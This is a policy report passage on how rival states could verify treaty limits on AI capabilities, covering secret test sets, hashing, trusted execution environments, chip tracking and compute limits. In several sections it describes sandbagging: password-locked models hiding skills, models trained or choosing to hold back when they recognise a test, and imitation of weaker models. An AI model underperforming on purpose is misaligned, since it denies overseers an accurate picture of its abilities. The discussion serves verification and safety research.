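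Test designers usually keep questions secret to prevent inflated scores. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a program that tests models on "blind" data and keeps that data out of their training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. A center at NIST also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company withheld the questions because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn those tests too closely (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

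Under a capability limit, the main danger is that a model scores too low. A developer that had the test questions could train its model to fail them while keeping its skill at everything else. To the testers, the failures would look like an ordinary lack of ability.

But the tested state also needs protection from unfair or intrusive questions. Its rival could write tasks much easier than the treaty intended, replace them after seeing the first results, or design them to make the model reveal its developer's methods. A government is unlikely to restrict a valuable model for exceeding the limit on a test it was never allowed to inspect.

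The states could guard against substituted questions with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can practically reconstruct a well-protected file from its code. The testers would publish the hash before the test and show the questions to the tested state afterward. Inspectors could then confirm that the questions hadn't changed and hear any objections to them. Each set of questions could be used only once, so the states would need a steady supply of new ones.

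A hash can't show that the questions were fair. Each state could write half of them, but it would know half the test in advance. If a state trained its model to fail the questions it wrote, a model that could solve 80 percent of the test would score 40. A safer design would count only the questions written by the rival or by a third country, after both states had checked their difficulty on a model that neither was trying to protect. If that model solved 30 percent of an agreed sample but 70 percent of the new questions, the new ones would be too easy.

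Secrecy also depends on where the test runs. The testers have to send each task to the computer that runs the model, and a developer who controls that computer can read the task. The states would therefore need a secure testing facility that both trusted.

### What already exists to build on

After its 2024 pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published two more exercises. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes tests of two downloadable models in ten languages, with 6,000 newly translated prompts, more than 130,000 prompts related to hacking, and 40 hacking tasks for agents. The third exercise, in July 2025, produced the results on tools, tokens and attempts that Seah and colleagues reported. Its testers started from the same settings and then changed them one at a time, so it's better evidence about settings than about differences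 in testers' skill.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each of the network's ten members did in the three exercises, and found no published exercise after those. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own tools. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any of the exercises. That division of labor can work among partners, but a state that wrote questions and couldn't run the test would have to take its rival's word for the score.

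The network has less experience with the hardest parts of a treaty test. Anyone could download the models used in the first two exercises and in the main hacking tests of the third, so the testers didn't need a rival to hand over a secret model. The members also had no obvious reason to want low scores.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarizes the guide's advice, which includes recording the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. Such records would help two states reproduce each other's results. But the guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts by experts to get around safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. A limit on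 hacking or pathogen design would depend heavily on these kinds of tests.

China doesn't belong to the network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States didn't take part in the third exercise, though the testers used an American version of the Cybench puzzles.

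Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss testing directly. On November 10, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The plan doesn't include testing a model together. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two countries might set up a system for reporting AI incidents, but didn't expect them to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive AI governance. Unofficial contacts are more active, though they involve discussions of risks and policy rather than joint tests. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes talks between American and Chinese experts, including several in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer,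 which let participants discuss sensitive issues without reaching a public consensus.

The two governments could start by repeating the 2024 pilot by American, British and Singaporean teams, using a downloadable model and ordinary programming tasks. Each would run the test separately, and then they would compare code and logs, much as American and Soviet scientists measured the same nuclear explosions in 1988. Neither would have to reveal a secret model or a dangerous skill. The pilot took about two months, and on the first attempt the teams' results on school math differed by more than six points.

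## How could one state test another's model without learning its secrets?

Washington and Beijing could test a downloadable model together at little risk, because anyone can already download it. A treaty would also have to cover unreleased models, and anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it consists of, has the model. The tester has secrets too, including its questions and its best methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Arms negotiators have long faced a similar problem, because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one country may expose things the other needs to keep secret.

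### Why rivals refuse inspections

An arms race costs both countries money and may leave them as evenly matched as before, so both could gain by agreeing to avoid it. They rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a country can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it. They try to explain why countries so often refuse inspections.

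Inspectors who visit a military base to check whether a country is arming may also learn how to attack the base. A workable agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to deter cheating, but secure enough that the inspecting country wouldn't rather exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

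Coe and Vaynman express the transparency requirement mathematically. Suppose a cheating country has a chance λ of completing a banned weapon in each period, and inspectors have a chance τ of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value that both countries together would lose if the agreement collapsed, G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon instead of being caught without it, and k is the cost of trying. If the countries care about the future almost as much as the present, the agreement can deter cheating only if:

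[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

In an invented example, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a cheater has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 39 percent chance of detecting the attempt. If the cheater's chance of success is 20 percent, inspectors need at least a 94 percent chance of detection. This is a bad sign for AI because models can change quickly.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the countries could add inspectors until τ was high enough. That doesn't hold for AI capabilities. Inspectors who could search every building in a country would eventually find a weapons factory, but testers with complete access to a model might still fail to elicit what it can do, so two rivals could solve the secrecy problem and still be unable to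 verify a limit.

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, but it looked guilty because it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programs also protected Saddam, so inspectors couldn't investigate it without learning how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that there would have been no war without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting Saddam. That is a strong claim, since it assumes the United States would have accepted a clean inspection result for a government it wanted to remove.

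The secret a state wants to protect may also be a weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, because limits on those would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its military stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. A government whose AI models are worse than its rival believes could have the same reason to refuse a test.

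The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Political change may matter as much as better sensors. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes Vaynman's later argument that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

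### Is AI too widely used to inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties to explain why some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors need to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspectors would see beyond what they need to check.

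| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements relied on intelligence |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear energy: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. States can tolerate this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. By the late 1970s, inspecting satellites would have revealed more about a state's other military technology. Satellites were also hard to separate from weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told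 Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", and expect AI to fall into it. They suggest that states limit behavior instead of capability. For example, a treaty could prohibit using AI to attack a power grid, whether or not each country had a model able to do so. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

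Vaynman and Volpe's argument applies only partly to a capability limit. If the limit covers every model above the line, inspectors don't have to tell military models from civilian ones, though they do have to tell more capable models from less capable ones, which is difficult for other reasons. The argument about integration is harder to avoid, because the same model might write software for a bank and plan operations for an army. But Vaynman and Volpe put only five of their 24 technologies in the dead zone, and one of those, biotechnology, is covered by a treaty, though a poorly verified one. Their theory also assumes that monitoring technology doesn't change. The INF sensor let inspectors check one fact without learning anything else, and an AI equivalent would make integration less of an obstacle.

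### Four checks

A state could conceal a capability by submitting a different model, learning the questions in advance, making the model underperform, or never declaring its best model. Verification therefore has to establish that the tested model is the one in use, that neither the weights nor the questions leak, that the test brings out enough of the model's capability, and that no undeclared model exists.

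*Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly separates declared from undeclared uses of computing power. It notes that even a perfect set of tests would fail if nobody could run it confidentially or if the testers didn't know about a hidden model. It also warns that a rational cheater will target the weakest check. If three checks each had a 90 percent chance of catching the kind of cheating they covered and a fourth had a 20 percent chance, a careful cheater would choose the kind covered by the fourth and face only a 20 percent chance of being caught.

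### Is the tested model the one in use?

Hashing, which would stop a tester from secretly changing the questions, could also identify a model. When the test began, software would compute a hash of the weights and the code that runs them, and the chip would sign it with a private key stored inside the chip. Inspectors would later request a signed hash from the servers where the developer uses the model and check that the two match, without seeing the weights. The hash should also cover the harness, since a different harness can change the score.

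This comparison is too exact for ordinary software development, because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cryptographically secured record of every change, which could show that the released model was the tested one with only small modifications. The parties would have to agree on what counts as small, and brief further training might change the weights only slightly but still add a dangerous skill.

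Inspectors could also check the model against its declared training. They would repeat the last part of the training run and confirm that it ended with the same hash. This would make it harder for a developer to hide a final stage that taught the model to fail the test.

If the model were on sale, inspectors could repeat the test as customers and compare the scores. Scher and Thiergart doubt this would help much between rival states, because the most advanced models may be available only inside the organizations that built them.

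### Keeping the weights and questions secret

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides its data from the chip's operator. Two states could use one for a test as follows:

1. Both governments examine the testing program and approve it.
2. The chip starts in its protected mode and issues a signed statement of the software it is running.
3. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the tester supplies encrypted questions. Each releases its decryption key only after checking the chip's statement.
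4. The program runs the test, and only the agreed results leave the protected area.

If the method works, the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the weights. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered it nearly solved in theory for basic tests but doubted that existing chips were secure enough. At that point, Nvidia's version for its H100 chip could use only one chip at a time, while large models run on many. Nvidia also hadn't designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

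That weakness matters more under a treaty than in ordinary business, because a state that holds the chip could spend months taking it apart in a laboratory with an intelligence agency's budget. If it extracted the private key, it could forge the chip's signature. It could then steal the questions and claim to have tested a model that it never loaded.

Both states would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Chinese and American officials might each suspect that the other country's chips contain a back door. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes openly published security designs and methods for scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its design, but lists both as research still to be done.

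The states could instead use a mutually trusted data center. Each government would check the security for itself, staff would live on site with little outside contact, and the network would let a lot of information in but very little out. If a model's weights filled a terabyte and only one megabyte could leave each day, copying the weights out would take about 2,700 years. The limit would protect ideas much less well, because a megabyte could hold a hundred test questions or a description of a new training method. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the developer had brought the right model.

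Resident inspectors could watch the developer's researchers run the test. This requires little new technology, but the inspectors must see enough to know the test is genuine, and what they see may be valuable to their own government. Scher and Thiergart also discuss an "evaluations bot", an AI system that the two countries would build together to run the tests and report only the result. The bot would have to resist manipulation by the model's owner, and Scher and Thiergart caution that AI systems capable enough for this work may not be trustworthy.

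Alternatively, each developer could test its own model, and inspectors could repeat some of the runs in a secure facility. If a developer falsified 10 of 200 runs, inspectors who repeated 20 at random would have about a 66 percent chance of including at least one false run. With 40, the chance would be about 90 percent. The repeated runs would have to match the originals closely enough for inspectors to tell fraud from ordinary variation. Even then, this method would detect only false reports, not a model that its developer had trained to fail, because that model would fail again when inspectors repeated the test.

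### How much access does good elicitation need?

With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers but can't see or change the model. This keeps the weights secret, though a rival with enough answers might train an imitation on them. Black-box access also limits what the tester can find. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. A tester who could only write prompts might have to guess the password. Further training on worked examples might restore the skill without it, but a tester who does that training on its own computers needs the weights.

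Scher and Thiergart note that effective tests may require repeated changes to the prompts, further training, or access to the model's internal workings. A trusted execution environment might support some of this. The tester could submit encrypted examples, and an approved program inside the environment could train a temporary copy of the model, test it and delete it, so the tester would never hold the weights. Scher and Thiergart say the difficulty would be specifying which code to approve and what the testers could see.

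Testers need to see more than a score because they elicit a model's capabilities by trial and error. OpenAI tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 after its staff examined the failed attempts and found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning. A tester who received only the original score of 13.3 percent wouldn't have known what to fix. But the records that help testers improve a test may also reveal how the developer built the model. Testers could read the records inside a trusted data center and take out only a verdict, but they would still remember what they had read.

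The three standards require different amounts of access:

| Standard | Access the tester needs | What the developer may expose | What the tester still can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Test records, hashes and repeats of some runs | Scores and a sample of the model's answers | Whether someone hid a test or the model held back |
| Elicitable, prompts only | Prompts and the tester's own harness, on a version without refusals | Answers that could help train an imitation | Skills that only further training would bring out |
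| Elicitable, with further training | Training inside a protected environment, or supervised use of the weights | Training methods, and the weights if security fails | Skills beyond the agreed effort |
| Possibility | Weights, training records and any method, with no time limit | Almost everything | Whether a better method exists |

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each step from the demonstrated standard to the possibility standard requires more transparency and leaves the tested state less secure. The largest jump is from prompting to further training, because further training puts the weights within the tester's reach. So whether both states could accept an elicitable standard that includes further training depends heavily on whether engineers can build a protected environment they both trust.

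### Finding undeclared models

A developer can copy a model's weights onto portable storage, so searching for the file is unlikely to uncover a hidden model, but inspectors can look for the chips that run it. Each data center would declare its chips and the work they had done. Inspectors would confirm as much of that work as possible, then calculate whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a violation.

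Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm 95 percent of them, the remaining 360,000 equal 500 chips working all month. That would be far too little to train a leading model from scratch but could be plenty to run one or train it further. The operator could also exploit uncertainty about how much computing a task needs. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10 units of computing might have used 15.

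This makes the method better suited to limiting training computation than to limiting capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, and says that small deployments would probably fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors.

Entire data centers may also be missing from the declarations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI identified facilities housing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It used public sources and looked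 only for large, visible sites, so intelligence agencies could probably find more.

New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them or their essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Their analysis leaves out consumer chips and considers only whether the monitoring is technically feasible, not whether governments would allow it.

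Governments could also look for the effects of a hidden model. Scher and Thiergart expect a powerful system in wide use to noticeably affect a country's economy. They make exceptions for hacking and AI research, which may leave few outward signs, but these are two of the capabilities a treaty would be most likely to limit.

### Six layers of verification

No single method has to catch every violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers, three based on hardware and three on people.

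| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Gives the fullest view of what chips do | States may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
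| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check total use, and inspectors repeat some work | Can be added to existing chips | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
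| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | May not need the rival's consent | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

According to the report, each layer, fully built, could verify compliance for large-scale computing by itself. If each of the six missed half of all violations, independently of the others, only 1.6 percent would escape all six. But the real chance of missing a hidden data center could be far higher, because such a site could defeat several layers at once. Inspectors can't attach a network tap or a power meter in a building they don't know about, so the hardware layers would work only if someone had tracked or modified the chips before they disappeared. A small, loyal staff would weaken whistleblowing and interviews, and would give spies fewer people to recruit.

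### How soon could states use these methods?

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each mechanism would take to design and introduce. A "high" feasibility rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. A "medium" rating means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report their own test results | High | Under 1 year |
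| Whistleblower programs | High | Under 1 year |
| Staff interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Accounting for computing use | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Secure record of changes to a model | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Confirming a model's identity in a trusted execution environment | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Running tests in a trusted execution environment | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Proof that elicitation was sufficient | Medium | 1–5 years |
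| Mutually trusted data center | Medium | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart made these estimates quickly and have low confidence in them. They also assumed political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nobody has made an effort on that scale, so the years since 2024 haven't necessarily brought the mechanisms closer. The estimate for proving sufficient elicitation is especially uncertain, because they say such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

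The quickest options either prove little, as with self-reported scores, or depend on people who might lie or stay silent. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so governments that wanted an agreement soon could send inspectors into each other's data centers. Britain refused this kind of inspection in the 1930s, and the United States decided it couldn't accept it in its own missile factories. Governments that waited for protected testing would expose less, but they might spend years without a reliable check on each other's secret models.

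## Why can a limit on possible capability not be verified?

A state couldn't verify that a rival's model complied with a possibility standard even if the rival gave it the model's weights, its training records and unlimited time to test it. One method that takes the model over the limit would be enough to prove a breach, but to prove compliance the state would have to show that no method does, including methods nobody has invented.

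### One success against any number of failures

Tests can show the least that a model can do but not the most. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this argument using the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one evaluation, the model exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory a program has set aside for it. When other researchers gave the model a new harness, it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. If a treaty had set the limit at 60 percent, the first testers would have wrongly concluded that the model was well below it.

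More attempts reduce uncertainty only about the method being tried. If a model fails a task in all 300 attempts, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its success rate with that method is below 1 percent. An attacker might still succeed, because a model with a success rate of half a percent has about a one in five chance of failing all 300 attempts, yet would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. More attempts with the same harness would not show how the model performs with a different one, because the tester has no sample of methods that nobody has tried.

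*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why questioning a model harder may not help. If the model can't detect a difference between two inputs that the evaluator can, it has to answer both the same way, and the evaluator can catch the mistake. But if the model detects every difference the evaluator does and more, it can answer as though it detected fewer, so no test of behavior can detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model. The proof doesn't cover how hard a perfect imitation would be to produce, and testers have caught imperfect ones, for example by adding random noise to a model's weights.

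Inspectors with access to a model's weights could try to prove mathematically that it lacks a skill. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) does this for very small networks, in some cases for every possible prompt. Its exact method took 40 seconds on a network 8 units wide but ran out of time on one 16 units wide. Large language models are thousands of units wide. The paper calls its demonstration a proof of concept, not a certificate for a real dangerous capability. A proof about prompts also wouldn't cover further training, which changes the network.

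There may be no general method for verifying a limit on possible capability. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that every procedure that approves only safe agents fails to approve some safe agent. The theorem concerns idealized programs with unlimited time and memory, and it doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. But it suggests that a treaty body that never cleared a dangerous system would also fail to clear some harmless ones.

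### Why a state might still want this standard

Only a possibility standard covers a capability that a rival is hiding or hasn't yet found. For example, the fictional model Heron could have scored 81 with a method that was still unknown. The other two standards would count that score only after someone had found the method. That could be too late if the model were downloadable, since nobody can recall the copies.

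How much this matters depends on who might use the capability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if the danger is human misuse, testers only have to find what attackers could find. They may have an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training, though they lose it if someone steals the weights. They also can't be sure of outdoing a foreign intelligence agency whose methods are classified. An AI system acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no human tester had discovered. A government that fears losing control of AI therefore has more reason than one that fears criminals to want a possibility standard.

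### Margins, further training and forecasts

A safety margin protects against an elicitation gap only if it is at least as wide as the gap. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 5 percent, so with the limit at 60 percent, catching it would have required a margin of 55 points. A suspicious rival could cite this case to demand an equally wide margin, and the model's owner could reply that most gaps are smaller. Neither could prove how wide the margin should be, because nobody can measure how far a score falls below what the best possible elicitation method would produce.

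Some developers also use margins to cover the time between tests. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an "alert threshold", models developed before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either. This works if warning signs appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart object that a milder skill and the dangerous one could appear simultaneously, or close enough together that both arrive between two tests.

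Intensive further training gives stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill. If testers train it on thousands of worked examples and it still can't do the task, it probably lacks the skill. But testers can write examples only of known attacks. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model had discovered a new type of software flaw, testers would have no examples of that flaw to use in training. A rival could also claim that the testers used too few examples, or that the developer had prepared the model to resist training.

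Testers can also forecast a large model's score from the scores of smaller models. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times as much computing as the last, score 10, 20 and 30 percent on a hacking test. If the trend holds, the next model should score about 40 percent, so a score of 15 would be a reason to suspect sandbagging. But each smaller model's score is also only a lower bound, and a better harness might raise all of them. The trend can also break when developers find a better way to train. If the developer supplied the smaller models, a rival could also object that the developer might have made the whole series look weak.

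### Making the developer prove it

Negotiators could treat every model as over the limit until its developer shows otherwise. Developers already write "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This is close to a possibility standard, but the suggested evidence for such claims is inspections and tests, which cover only some of the ways to modify or use a system. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) says that tests of dangerous capability assume the model is performing as well as it can, which a distrustful rival has no reason to believe.

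Google DeepMind published a narrower argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that an AI could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers examined the argument for about a day a week over three months.

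The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. They pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more, although nobody was hiding anything. They also cited a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, though that is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind's claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory, and they found no explanation of how long it would remain valid. A rival government could raise all these objections without showing that Gemini had the skills it was said to lack.

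*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that similarly argues that a model lacks the ability to act stealthily. It lists unresolved objections, including that added tools or memory might give the model that ability. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the argument and relying on controls around the model instead. This may work inside a company, but it would do little to reassure a rival state, because the model's owner operates the controls and could switch them off.

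Reversing the burden of proof changes which party loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't produce more evidence. If the parties required conclusive proof, probably no advanced model would pass, and the capability limit would become a ban on advanced models. If they accepted less, they would have to agree on how much testing was enough, which would turn the limit into an elicitable standard.

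### Could anyone prove that a test was thorough enough?

Scher and Thiergart consider whether testers could show that an evaluation would be reliable even if the developer or the model were trying to score badly, which is a more modest goal than proving that no method exists. They estimate that this would take one to five years, but warn that it "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems". The estimate and the warning could both be right if a testing method that works on today's models fails on more capable ones.

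They give no separate argument for the warning, but elsewhere they explain why testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability. Testers may lack resources or access, better techniques may remain undiscovered, and the developer or the model may underperform on purpose. A treaty could provide money and access but not techniques that nobody knows, and a more capable model may also be better at recognizing a test and holding back.

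This judgment is not independent of Barnett and Thiergart's, because Thiergart co-wrote both papers and all three researchers wrote them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers there have since proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Mahran, who works at a software company, reached a similar conclusion about tests of behavior in a different way.

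### Limiting computation instead

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Their MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

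| Activity | Amount | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Over 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 Nvidia H100s or equivalent | Only at declared, monitored sites |

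These limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. But inspectors can check computation without eliciting a model's capabilities. They can calculate the most operations a group of chips could perform by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that could stay unmonitored, would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. The same chips could reach the limit for further training in about ten weeks, so the draft is much weaker against someone who secretly retrains an existing model.

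Russia similarly wanted to limit the speed of American interceptors in the 1990s because outsiders could measure speed more easily than capability. Such a substitute is useful only while it tracks the capability that people fear. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training computation would produce a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements. One prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷, which is a thousand times the lowest limit.

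The match between computation and capability also gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year without breaking the limit. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years, and reduce the largest unmonitored group of chips from 16 to one in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

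The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Inspectors would have to monitor what thousands or tens of thousands of researchers were working on, which is much harder than counting chips. The draft also still relies partly on capability tests. If a permitted training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations shows worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body can order a pause, but that decision would again depend on which abilities testers had managed to elicit.

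Existing models are another gap. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released many of them for anyone to download. The draft limits how much more these models can be trained, but its training limits don't cover better prompts or harnesses. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 5 to 71 percent came from a new harness and used no training computation.

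## Does any common standard favor the side that is better at testing?

If one government's testers regularly found better harnesses than the other's, a capability limit worded identically for both could restrict one government's models and miss the other's. Which government benefited would depend on whether each tested its own models or the other's.

### An invented example

Suppose states A and B agree to restrict any model that scores 100 or more on some scale. A model's ceiling is the score it would get with the best possible elicitation. A's best model has a ceiling of 130 and B's has a ceiling of 115, but nobody knows either figure. Everyone is honest, but A's testers bring out 90 percent of any model's ceiling, while B's bring out 75 percent.

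| Arrangement | Score of A's model | Score of B's model | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | 117 | 86 | A only |
| Cross-testing | 97.5 | 103.5 | B only |
| Joint protocol at B's level of skill | 97.5 | 86 | Neither |
| Pooled methods, at A's level of skill | 117 | 103.5 | Both |

Both models can exceed 100, but only pooled methods show this. In every row, the agreement restricts exactly the models that someone tested with A's full skill. Having good testers therefore hurts A under self-testing and helps it under cross-testing.

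The joint protocol treats both models alike but still favors A, whose own staff can get 117 from a model that officially scores 97.5. Pooling removes this advantage, but it requires A to teach B how to get 103.5 instead of 86 from B's own model. An agreement meant to limit dangerous capability would then increase B's by about 17 points.

The difference in skill matters only for models with ceilings between about 111 and 133, which A's testers would flag and B's would not. If ceilings rise by 20 percent every six months, a country's best models will take six months to pass through that range, so A's advantage under cross-testing is only a six-month delay. But the delay comes just after A's models have become dangerous enough to restrict.

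A possibility standard would cover both models regardless of who tested them. Testing skill would still matter, though, because someone would have to prove a breach. A could produce a score of 103.5 for B's model, while B could get only 97.5 from A's and so couldn't prove a breach.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

American models seem to have the higher ceiling, but that isn't evidence of whose testers are better, so we can't assume that A is the United States and B is China.

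The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, already evaluates Chinese models without a treaty. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, though the gap varied greatly by subject.

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
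|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | 71% |

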